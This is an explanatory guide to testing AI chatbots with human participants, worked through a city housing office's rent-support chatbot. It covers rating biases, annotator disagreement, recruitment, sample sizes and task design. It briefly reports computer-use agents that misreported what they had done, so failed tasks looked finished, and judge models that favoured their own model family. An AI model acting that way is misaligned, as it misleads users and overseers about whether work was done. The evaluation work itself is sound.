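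Of the conversations that the annotators rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of all 150, so a high rating was no evidence that the agent had completed the task. The researchers had selected the transcripts to cover different kinds of case, so agents would not necessarily fail this often in practice, but the ratings should still have separated the successes from the failures. Ratings of clarity, respect, perceived helpfulness and willingness to return were no better at separating them. One conversation that broke off in the middle of the task received the highest human rating of any from the deliberately weakened versions of the agent.

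The annotators in this study were reading about an invented customer's booking, and people who use a system themselves may judge it more accurately. *GAUGE* includes some evidence on this from earlier mathematics tutoring sessions, where 38.7% of the conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 had ended in a wrong answer. By contrast, *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), an evaluation of models that hold spoken conversations, reports a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect) between progress on tasks and users' satisfaction.

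The difference may arise because some failures are easier for users to notice. Someone who asks a voice assistant to do several things may notice when one of them hasn't happened, while a tenant who follows bad advice may not find out until a letter arrives weeks later. The rent chatbot's mistakes seem similarly hard to notice, so high ratings would be weak evidence that it gives good advice.

Users can also be dissatisfied when an agent completes the original task in full. This happened with some agents in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Other tasks failed but looked finished, partly because the agent misreported what it had done. A tenant who gets the correct answer but feels insulted may not come back, so the housing office has reason to collect ratings as well as outcomes.

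### What participants' ratings respond to

Ratings also depend on what people hear about a system before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people in the United States and assigned each person one of six GPT and Claude models. An introductory page either described the model accurately, presented it as a stronger one, or presented it as a weaker one. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

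Before they started, people given the flattering description rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those given the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. The description made no difference to the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's actual ability. How people's opinion of the model changed was predicted by whether it had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it, but not by the quality of their work.

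The three tasks were creative, and GPT-5 scored the results. Ratings might follow performance more closely on tasks with a clear right answer that participants could check. Rent advice has a right answer, but participants can't easily check it, so the housing office should expect some of the same effect. It can at least introduce the assistant to every participant in the same words that the public website will use. If the office calls it "a prototype" in testing and "your official housing assistant" on the website, ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and the public may also be less inclined than testers to check the advice.

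### What annotators miss

Annotators have limited time and often limited knowledge, though their judgments don't depend on a good mood or a successful chat. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) documented the consequences as developers were increasingly using human preferences to train and compare models. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in models' answers, and another gave each answer an overall score. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors did.

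The researchers then told the models to write either confidently or cautiously and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own more careful checks of a smaller sample.

| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

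Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew the hypothesis and admit that their labels were not strictly unbiased, but the gap for confident answers is more than tenfold. Lack of time may partly explain it. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they must usually have spent less than three minutes on a pair.

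Current models make fewer factual errors than the very old ones in that study, but the problem remains because the remaining errors may be harder to spot and current models still usually write fluently and confidently. In *GAUGE*, the annotators also lacked evidence, since the transcript alone did not show whether the booking had changed. The housing office should give its annotators the current rules on grants and reviews, and enough paid time to use them. Annotators who work from the transcript alone will probably miss a wrong deadline in a well-written reply.

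### When annotators disagree for good reasons

Reference material can settle whether a deadline is right, but not whether a reply is offensive or unsafe. People with different experiences may reasonably disagree about that, yet most labelling projects ask only three to five people about each conversation. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States who were diverse in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person judged all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. After the researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, each conversation still had 104 sets of answers.

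Safety experts also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of all conversations, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. A company that relied on the majority would have passed many conversations that its experts considered unsafe. But the experts also wrote the company's guidelines and may have applied a stricter standard than the public would want, so these results do not prove them right.

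Agreement also varied with the raters' background, but the pattern depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another more than other groups did on one measure, and White raters did on two others. These results show how consistent each group was, not whether one group was stricter than another. Aroyo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments differently from people outside those groups. They found that some characteristics mattered more than others, and acknowledge that it is hard to separate sincere disagreement from mistakes and badly written questions.

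More recently, Wallach and colleagues have treated choosing annotators as part of designing the measure. For demeaning text, language experts may be better at recognising the patterns, while members of the groups concerned know what it is like to read them. Crowdworkers are usually cheapest but may need more training. The housing office can have housing advisers check whether the advice is correct, and hire people who have applied for rent support, including some who speak limited English, to judge whether a reply treats the tenant with respect. It keeps every label together with the annotator's background. If three of five annotators call a reply respectful but the two with limited English find it humiliating, recording only the majority label would hide the most useful part of the result.

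### What language models' labels can replace

A language model can label thousands of transcripts in the time a person needs for a few. Schwartz and Waters plan to have people and a model each label the same sessions with the same scoring rules, so that evaluators can see where the labels differ.

Bodhwani and colleagues found that a model's accuracy in judging customer service conversations depends heavily on what information it receives and what evaluators ask it. With one set of instructions, the model received only the conversation and rated how satisfied a customer would feel. Of the conversations it approved, 32.7% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. With another set, the model also received the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and judged whether the agent had resolved the problem. The failure rate among approved conversations was then 20.0%.

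The second set of instructions worked much better for ranking. Across 25 versions of the agents, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by actual success. When two agents had similar success rates, however, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Models also gave higher scores to agents from their own model family. A model's labels can therefore help a developer notice that a new version has broken something, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two good versions or deciding whether a single system is safe to release.

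For the rent chatbot, the office can give the labelling model the tenant's situation, the current rules and the answer key. The office can then use the labels to choose which transcripts to read closely, and have housing advisers check a random sample. The sample should include conversations that the model labelled acceptable, because otherwise nobody would find the errors it missed.

### Choose the primary measure and the groups

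The office uses the checked outcome as its primary measure, the result on which the decision mainly depends. After each conversation, the participant picks a next step from a list, such as sending a missing document, asking for a review or calling an adviser the same day. The choice counts as correct if it matches the answer key. This is the closest the office can get to measuring what it cares about without waiting to see what happens to real tenants.

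The measure has weaknesses. A list may remind people of options they would not have thought of, and choosing a step is easier than carrying it out. Some participants may also know the answer already, so a high score would not prove that the chatbot helped. The other three kinds of measure remain in the test as secondary results that can help explain a success or failure.

The office also has to decide whose results to report separately. It divides the tenants who might need rent support into four groups.

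| Group | Share of these tenants |
|---|---|
| Regular chatbot users fluent in English | 45% |
| Occasional chatbot users fluent in English | 20% |
| Chatbot users with limited English | 25% |
| People who have never used a chatbot | 10% |

Each person must belong to exactly one group, or the shares would not add up to 100%. In a screening survey, people therefore first report whether they have ever used a chatbot. Those who have not go into the last group, whatever their level of English. The others answer a question about their English, and only the fluent ones then report how often they use chatbots. This keeps the groups simple, but the last group mixes fluent speakers with people who have limited English. If that group does badly, researchers may not be able to tell whether inexperience with chatbots or limited English was responsible.

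### Fix the pass mark before collecting data

The office sets its pass mark at 80% correct overall, weighting each group by its share of tenants, and at least 70% in every group. It chose 80% because reviews of past calls suggest that its phone advisers send about that share of callers to the right step. The 70% minimum came out of discussions with the tenants' association. Without it, the chatbot could pass with 90% in both fluent groups, 65% among users with limited English and 60% among people new to chatbots. The overall result would be just under 81%, even though it had failed more than a third of the people in each of the last two groups.

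The office writes down the measure and the marks before the first session, partly because a test with many results will usually contain a good one. With four kinds of measure, each reported for four groups and for everyone together, the office will have 20 results. Suppose a chatbot that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of looking good on each of them through luck in who took part. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one lucky result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Results from the same conversations are related, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. If the office chose its main measure afterwards, it could pick one that looked good by luck without realising it.

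The pass mark needs the same protection. If the chatbot scores 77%, someone who has spent a year on the project can easily argue that 75% would have been a reasonable standard. That may be true, but nobody can tell whether the office would have accepted the argument before it knew the score. If the office lowers the standard to fit whatever result it gets, the test can't lead to a decision against release.

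CIRCLE should be clearer about when measures are finalised. Schwartz and colleagues describe measures as part of the design stage, but they also list finalised metrics among the products of the fourth stage, after the sessions have taken place. A team that followed the list literally could choose its primary measure after seeing the data. It is safer to finalise the primary measure in the second stage and leave only exploratory measures for later.

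Schwartz and colleagues expect evaluators to adjust metrics and sampling when recruitment falls short or equipment fails, and they ask for a record of every departure from the plan. If the city changes its rules halfway through the test, some answers in the old key will be wrong, and the office has to replace it. The office should note the date, the reason and whether anyone had already seen the results, then report the score under both keys. It can decide in advance how to handle problems that are easy to foresee, such as participants who close the chat early or answer "I don't know". It counts both as not correct, because a tenant who leaves without knowing what to do has not received the help the chatbot is meant to give.

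## Recruiting people who resemble the users

The housing office has decided what to measure and for which groups of tenants. It now needs participants from each group, and every recruitment method leaves some people out.

| Source | Who tends to be missing | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers on an open comparison site | People who have never heard of the site, and visitors who leave without voting | No payments to participants, but someone has to fund the site and the models |
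| Paid online panel | People who are rarely online, don't speak the panel's language or live where it has few members | Hourly payments, the panel's fee and time spent on screening |
| Community organisations | People who have no contact with any organisation | Staff time, and often interpreters, rooms and payments to the organisation |
| A product's own users | People who gave up on the product or never started | Little to find them, but time to arrange consent and privacy checks |

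### Volunteers on open comparison sites

The best-known source of volunteers is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. It opened in May 2023, and two years later its operators, then called LMArena, reported more than 3 million votes (LMArena, 2025). A visitor types any message and sees replies from two models side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, calling it a tie or rejecting both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the choice.

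Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of one-to-one contests. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. A win against a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win against a weak one.

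*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the votes come only from people who chose to use the site and then to vote. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed about 136,000 votes from 2025 and could divide the voters only by the language of their messages, because the data contained no personal details. The most common languages were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. An evaluator can't use records like these to pick out voters who resemble rent-support applicants.

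The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, to collect votes in French. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report that it drew more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026 without offering payments or prizes or requiring accounts. They regard this as evidence of spontaneous public interest. But schools and universities use the site widely, and science and education make up almost a third of the topics. A vote cast because a teacher opened the site in class is weak evidence of such interest. The researchers also expected a national course in digital skills to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026, which could change the mix of voters considerably. They call the site's ranking indicative, partly because its users select themselves.

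### The dispute over Arena's rankings

A ranking based on volunteers' votes also depends on how the operators treat the companies they rank. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and could choose to publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in a single month before it released Llama 4.

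The best of several scores is partly luck, so picking it inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. The housing office chose its main measure in advance for the same reason.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models much more often than others. The highest daily share for OpenAI or Google was 34%, about ten times the highest share for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. A company whose models appear more often gets more messages and votes to learn from. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. To find out how much such data might help, they trained a model on mixtures containing increasing shares of Arena data. As the share rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

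Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its competitors.

Arena's operators disputed much of the study. In their public reply, they said that their rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. They calculated that a company that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would fade as new votes arrived. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, a small advantage that could still reverse the order of two closely matched models. The operators also pointed out that ArenaHard uses a language model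 as its judge, so the training experiment is only indirect evidence about human votes.

One disagreement is mostly about definitions. The operators complained that the study put open models at 8.8%, when they said the true figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues separately report 29.7% for models that anyone can download but whose developers keep other parts private. Together, the two categories make up 38.5%, close to the operators' figure.

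Arena has since adopted some of the study's recommendations. Under its rules as of April 2026, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site keeps a public list of retired models. The score of a model that was tested privately before release stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. But companies may still test several versions in private and withdraw them, with no maximum number. Singh and colleagues had recommended a fixed limit, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. The site also still shows new and leading models more often, although it reweights the votes to keep this from affecting the scores.

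Arena's paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year at the current rate, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026 (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). If the companies it ranks are among its customers, Arena has a financial reason to please them, but this doesn't show that anyone has altered a ranking.

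The housing office has only one chatbot to evaluate, so even a perfectly fair ranking of models by visitors' preferences would be of little use to it.

### Paid panels

A panel company keeps profiles of its members, so evaluators can request particular kinds of people. Panels can also recruit widely. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants described themselves and their values in a survey, and 1,396 of them then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. Participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £15,750 in total.

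The sample is less global than you might expect from the number of countries. Prolific could supply samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity only in the UK and the US, and each had to include at least 300 people. These two samples made up about 40% of the participants, and Kirk and colleagues still noticed some skew in them. For the rest of the world, they set up 33 separate country studies, with quotas to stop the countries with the most panel members from dominating. These studies shared about 900 places, an average of 27 each. Together, they can show that people in different regions may want different things from a model, but samples of this size are too small to describe what people in any one country want.

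Everyone in PRISM spoke English, and 84% had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 65% of PRISM's participants were White.

Meta researchers have since recruited more people who use languages other than English. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India through the polling company YouGov. The samples closely matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, but participants only chose between prepared replies in a local language, a simpler task than holding a conversation. For a separate dataset, Community Alignment, the researchers hired 3,603 people through a data-labelling platform to hold conversations of two to four turns. About two-thirds of the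 resulting comparisons are not in English. These participants earned $28 to $90 an hour, several times the rate in PRISM. Only 2,215 of them are in the subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

Zhang and colleagues also show why diverse recruitment may not be enough. When they asked models for four replies to the same everyday question, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply that leaned towards traditional values, so a participant who wanted such a reply usually could not choose one. The housing office could make a similar mistake if it recruited tenants with limited English but gave them a chatbot screen without the language option that the public website will have.

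In some countries, panels have too few members to be usable. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in five countries to compare their models, but Prolific lacked enough participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so they recruited 176 people in only India, Brazil and Japan. They built their training data without panels, starting from a survey of values with nationally representative samples in 92 countries. Language models turned the answers of 2,000 respondents from 20 of those countries into about 500,000 invented examples of preferred and less preferred replies. This method provides information about people whom panels miss, but it can't show where they would get stuck in a conversation, because none of the respondents used a chatbot for the project.

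Even in countries with large panels, evaluators who use quotas can only choose among people who joined. A 75-year-old panel member may fit census-based quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, but does online tasks for money and so is probably more comfortable with unfamiliar software than most people of that age. Some panel members also lie about who they are, so evaluators need to check their answers.

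### Community organisations

Evaluators can also recruit through groups that people already trust or through a public appeal to a community. For example, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, trained several versions of a model for Basque, which has about a thousandth as much web text as English and had no public collection of instructions and answers for training a chatbot. They invited any Basque speaker to compare the versions, and in 14 days about 1,680 people contributed 12,890 judgements.

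Participants wrote their own messages and judged the two replies separately on content and on the quality of the Basque. If they preferred one model's content and the other's Basque, they also chose which reply was better overall. The researchers separated the two qualities because some models produced poor Basque, a problem evaluators rarely face in English. A tenant with limited English might similarly need to distinguish a reply that is wrong from one that is hard to understand.

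The appeal was open to everyone, but most of those who responded had a university degree and spoke Basque natively or very well. The researchers knew this because participants had to give their education and language level when they registered. Without that information, the 1,680 volunteers could easily have passed for a cross-section of Basque speakers. The researchers also offered prizes for activity, which increased participation but attracted some people who clicked through as many comparisons as possible and had to be found and banned, partly by hand. Paying a fixed amount per session would give people less reason to rush through comparisons.

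Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has used institutions across Asia to find people with local knowledge. In November and December 2024, it ran a multilingual red teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit testing organisation. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that no organisation could test across the region's languages and cultures alone. More than 350 people in nine countries tried to make four models produce stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that more than 50 participants "came together" for the exercise, so the larger total probably includes people who took part remotely.

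Local participants can recognise an insult that an outsider would miss, but they may not resemble ordinary users. According to a University of Tokyo event notice (2024), the six people from Japan came from two universities, a national research institute, the government's AI safety institute and an industry association. That group was well suited to finding failures, but not to estimating how often the Japanese public encounters them. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next exercise, which had fewer participants but covered more countries. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leaked data.

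The housing office can approach the tenants' association, English classes and advice centres, which reach people who would never join a panel. But a class teacher may help a struggling learner with the chatbot, which would make the chatbot seem better than it is. Tenants may also feel that they have to take part to stay on good terms with an adviser. The office therefore asks the organisations to pass on invitations and has its own staff run the sessions. This still misses tenants who belong to no group and attend no class, and they may be the ones who most need clear written advice.

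### A product's own users

People who already use a product don't need to be told to imagine being its users. They also bring real problems, as the Fitbit app users did when Google researchers asked them about their symptoms. But a sample of Fitbit users leaves out people who don't have the app. Similarly, a company that asks its current customers about a chatbot will hear little from those who found it useless and left, so a high success rate may partly reflect their absence.

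The rent chatbot has no users yet, but the phone line and the web page do. The office can ask callers at the end of a call whether they would take part in a test. Callers have needed rent support, and some phone because they dislike websites, so they fill a gap in the panel. They are less useful for learning about tenants who never contacted the office. Callers may also worry that taking part, or refusing, will affect their application. The office has to tell them that it won't, and keep the test records separate from the case files.

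### Choose groups by what could change the conversation

Stratified sampling means recruiting a set number of people from each of several groups, or strata. Evaluators often take these groups from the census because panels already hold the information. *HUMAINE*, a comparison of 28 models described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), used 22 groups based on country, age, ethnicity and politics. Those categories suit a study of preferences, but a tenant's political party is unlikely to affect whether they send the right payslip.

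Census categories may also reveal little about how people will use a model. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that some personal characteristics were associated with some topics, but people with varied backgrounds raised every topic. For each possible group, evaluators can ask how its members might differ in what they type, what they notice in the reply, or what they do afterwards. If nobody can suggest a difference, the characteristic probably doesn't need its own quota.

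| Characteristic | How it could affect a session | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Level of English | The tenant may describe the problem in very few words or misread a deadline | Recruits a separate group |
| Experience with chatbots | A newcomer may not realise that a follow-up question is possible | Recruits separate groups |
| Age | Older tenants may find small text or typing harder | Recruits at least 60 people aged 65 or over in each group |
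| Disability | A screen reader may skip a button, or a long reply may defeat someone with dyslexia | Runs extra sessions with people who use screen readers |
| Ethnicity and gender | The chatbot may respond differently to a name or a dialect | Records both and looks for gaps, without quotas |

The last row is included because a model may treat people unequally even when there is no obvious mechanism. Drawing partly on native speakers' judgements of ChatGPT's replies, Fleisig (2026) concludes in *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* that language models reinforce discrimination against dialects. A tenant who speaks such a dialect would count as fluent in the office's screening survey but might receive worse answers.

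The office can't give every characteristic its own full-sized group, because the combinations multiply. Splitting its four groups by three age bands and by disability would create 24 groups, which would require 9,600 participants at 400 per group. Setting a minimum number of older people within each group would cost much less, but with 60 people the office could detect only a large difference.

In addition to the main sample, the office recruits 15 people who use screen readers, which read a page aloud to people who can't see it well. If a fault would stop one in five screen-reader users, the chance that at least one of the 15 encounters it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. Fifteen people are too few to estimate a success rate, but the office can fix a fault such as a broken button without knowing that rate.

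### Recruit extra people who don't use chatbots

People who have never used a chatbot make up 10% of the tenants who might need rent support, so a sample of 1,600 that matched the tenants exactly would include only 160 of them. If 70% of those 160 succeeded, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, which is too wide for a useful comparison with the office's 70% minimum. The office therefore oversamples this group, recruiting more of them than their share of tenants would require. With 400 people, the margin falls to about 4.5 points.

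Oversampling distorts the overall result unless the office corrects for it by post-stratification, which weights each group's results by its share of tenants. Equal groups also make the overall result slightly less precise, raising the margin of error from about 2.0 points to 2.2 at a success rate of 80%. This small loss is worth accepting because the office learns much more about the two smallest groups.

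The office may find it hard to recruit 400 people who have never used a chatbot. In PRISM, only 16% of participants had not knowingly used a language model, and that was in 2023, when far fewer people used them. Suppose the figure on a panel is now 5%. The office would have to screen 8,000 members to find 400, and at one minute each and £9 an hour, the screening alone would cost £1,200. Even then, it would find only people who are happy to fill in surveys online. So the office looks for most of this group through its phone line, libraries and the tenants' association, and lends a tablet to anyone who needs one.

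If the newcomers come from libraries and the regular users from a panel, a gap between their results could be due to where the office found them. A librarian's presence might make people more careful, for example. The office can check for this by recruiting some people in every group through each route. If regular users from libraries do about as well as those from the panel, the route probably doesn't explain a large gap.

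Some people in this group have never had a reason to try a chatbot, while others refuse to use one. A test can show how the first kind of person manages a first conversation. Someone who takes part only for the payment, and would phone the office in real life, provides weak evidence about how the public will use the chatbot. The office asks everyone beforehand whether they would choose the chatbot, the web page or the phone line. It also counts the people who decline the test because they don't want to use a chatbot, since those tenants will still need someone to answer the phone.

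### How many people to recruit

The number of participants needed depends mainly on the smallest difference that evaluators want to detect. The housing office wants to notice if one group succeeds 60% of the time and another only 50%. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a difference when the groups do equally well, and wants an 80% chance, called the test's power, of detecting the 10-point difference if it is real.

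A standard formula then gives the number of people in each group:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 388

The 1.96 comes from the 5% condition and the 0.842 from the 80% condition. The square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance, and 0.55 is the average of the two success rates. The office rounds 388 up to 400, which leaves only 12 spare people in each group. The Oxford researchers had to replace 98 of their 1,298 participants after a technical fault. At a similar rate, the office would lose about 30 people from each group, so it should be ready to recruit replacements.

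Success rates near 50% vary the most by chance, so this calculation is cautious. To distinguish 80% from 70%, rates closer to its pass marks, the office would need only about 294 people per group. Detecting smaller differences takes many more people because the formula divides by the square of the gap. To distinguish 55% from 50%, the office would need about 1,565 per group.

| Difference to detect | People per group | People in four groups | Payments |
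|---|---|---|---|
| 80% against 70% | 294 | 1,176 | £3,528 |
| 60% against 50%, rounded up | 400 | 1,600 | £4,800 |
| 55% against 50% | 1,565 | 6,260 | £18,780 |

Payments are £3 per person, assuming a 20-minute session at £9 an hour. This doesn't cover the panel's fee, screening, interpreters, the screen-reader sessions or the housing advisers who check transcripts. For the people who are hardest to find, these costs may well exceed the £3. An office that budgets only for payments may be tempted to fill the last places with whoever is available on the panel, which would defeat much of the purpose of choosing groups.

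### What a test with no failures can rule out

A sample large enough to compare success rates may still be too small to find rare, serious failures. Suppose the office worries that the chatbot might tell a tenant with an eviction notice to wait before doing anything. If this never happens in 300 sessions involving an eviction notice, the office might conclude that the chatbot is safe.

But if the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 sessions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate of 1% is still just plausible. A shortcut called the rule of three says that after n sessions without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. If 20,000 tenants with eviction notices used the chatbot, a 1% failure rate would mean bad advice for 200 of them.

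As with over-reliance, only sessions in which the failure could have happened count towards n, so the office can't use all 1,600 if most participants were asking about a missing payslip. The rule also assumes that the participants resemble the tenants who will use the chatbot. If the dangerous reply appears mainly when someone writes in broken English, 300 sessions with fluent speakers provide almost no reassurance. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, the office would need 3,000 eviction sessions without a failure, and paying participants for those alone would cost £9,000.

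## Designing realistic tasks and settings

The housing office has decided whom to recruit and now needs a task for them. As the Oxford and Fitbit studies showed, problems that matter to participants rarely have answers known for certain, so evaluators have to decide whether relevance to participants or a known answer matters more.

### Four kinds of task

| Task | What makes it realistic | What evaluators give up | How it tends to fail in the transcripts |
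|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own topic | People know the background and choose what to ask | A shared answer key, since few people raise the same problem | Small talk, trick questions for the model, or one message and an early exit |
| A written case to act out | People deal with a likely situation in their own words | A real motive and first-hand knowledge of the problem | Sentences copied from the case, and no follow-up questions |
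| A proxy scenario | People can act naturally without risk to anyone | Certainty that the result applies to the real risk | People treat the task as a game, or stop at the first refusal |
| The participant's real task over days or weeks | People have a reason to get it right and may see the consequences | Control over difficulty and timing, and many of the participants | Sessions shrink to the required minimum, then stop |

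Letting participants choose their own topics works well for testing general assistants, which is why HUMAINE did so. This approach is a poor fit for the rent chatbot because most panel members have no rent problem and would have to make one up.

A proxy scenario, like ARIA's spoilers scenario, could help test privacy. The office can't let participants search real tenants' files, but it can load invented records into the chatbot and ask a few people to find out whether a neighbour got the grant. If the chatbot reveals nothing, that is only weak evidence that it would withstand a determined neighbour, who would try for longer.

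The office uses written cases for its main sample because it scores its primary measure against an answer key. It also invites 40 callers with live problems to try the chatbot, and an adviser confirms the right step before any of them acts on a reply. Forty callers are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. But if they ask many more follow-up questions than people with written cases, the written cases may not reflect how people use the chatbot for their own problems.

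Software can find copied instructions by flagging any first message that shares, say, eight consecutive words with the case. The other signs need more judgement. A person who asks which payslip to send may need only one reply, so the lack of a follow-up question proves little. Leaving without answering when the chatbot asks for the date on a letter is more worrying. Real tenants do this too, so the office keeps such sessions in its results. If early exits are common on the panel but rare among the 40 callers, the task or the payment is a more likely cause than the chatbot.

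### Writing a case that leaves the participant something to decide

The quickest way to write a case is to summarise the problem. The office's first draft reads:

> The housing office refused your application for a rent support grant on 20 March because your income was too high. It was only high because you worked overtime in February. You have 14 days to ask for a review. Ask the chatbot how to get a review.

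A participant could paste this into the chat and get a perfect answer. It contains every relevant fact, uses the office's own vocabulary and gives away both the correct step and the deadline. The second draft describes a life and leaves the problem for the participant to find:

> You rent a flat with your daughter and work in a bakery. In February you covered a colleague's shifts for three weeks. Your brother thinks you should move somewhere cheaper. Today is 27 March, and this letter came in the morning post. Use the assistant to decide what to do.

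The letter is an image of a page dated 20 March. It reads "we are unable to make an award" and gives the household's assessed income and the limit. The participant has to notice that the extra shifts explain the income and that the date matters. The task includes the brother's opinion because real problems come with irrelevant details. The correct step is to ask for a review by 3 April.

A companion case keeps the same household, but the letter now asks for February's payslip. The office's phone advisers had warned that tenants often describe such a letter as a refusal. If a participant types "they turned me down" in either case, the chatbot can't tell which letter arrived unless it asks.

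Showing the letter as a picture prevents copying, but screen readers can't read it, so participants who use screen readers get the letter as text. Participants with limited English read the background in their own language and the letter in English, as they would at home.

A case can also be too obscure. Real tenants know their own working hours, but participants have only read about theirs, so the case stays visible during the chat. Afterwards the office asks two simple questions about it, such as whether the household's income had recently changed. Someone who gets these wrong may have failed because of the case rather than the chatbot. Before the test begins, two housing advisers solve every case separately, and about 20 people try each one. Many first messages at Oxford were incomplete, so if nobody leaves out an important fact, the case is probably still too helpful.

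### A four-week trial

A single session can't reveal effects that build up slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI. Participants in the United States used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use that interferes with daily life.

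The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of mode and conversation type. The three modes were text, a neutral voice, and a more expressive "engaging" voice. The three conversation types were any topic, a set personal topic such as what the participant was grateful for, and a set impersonal topic such as how history shaped technology.

The setting was fairly natural. People downloaded the ordinary ChatGPT app and signed in with accounts that the researchers had configured. Each day they received an email with the task and a short survey, and each week they also received a longer questionnaire. They were paid $100 for completing the study.

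Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) remained in the final sample. The researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session or used the wrong mode. The results therefore describe people who were unusually willing to keep going, and would exclude anyone who stopped because the chatbot upset them.

| Condition | Average use per day |
|---|---|
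| Text | 4.35 minutes |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes |
| Set impersonal topics | 4.92 minutes |
| Set personal topics | 5.12 minutes |
| Any topic | 6.02 minutes |

After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice mode ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. The differences were small, at most 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The adjustment makes them harder to interpret because the mode affected how long people talked, so people who spent equal time in different modes may differ in other ways.

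Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute this to the chatbot. Every participant used one, so the season or a holiday could explain the change equally well.

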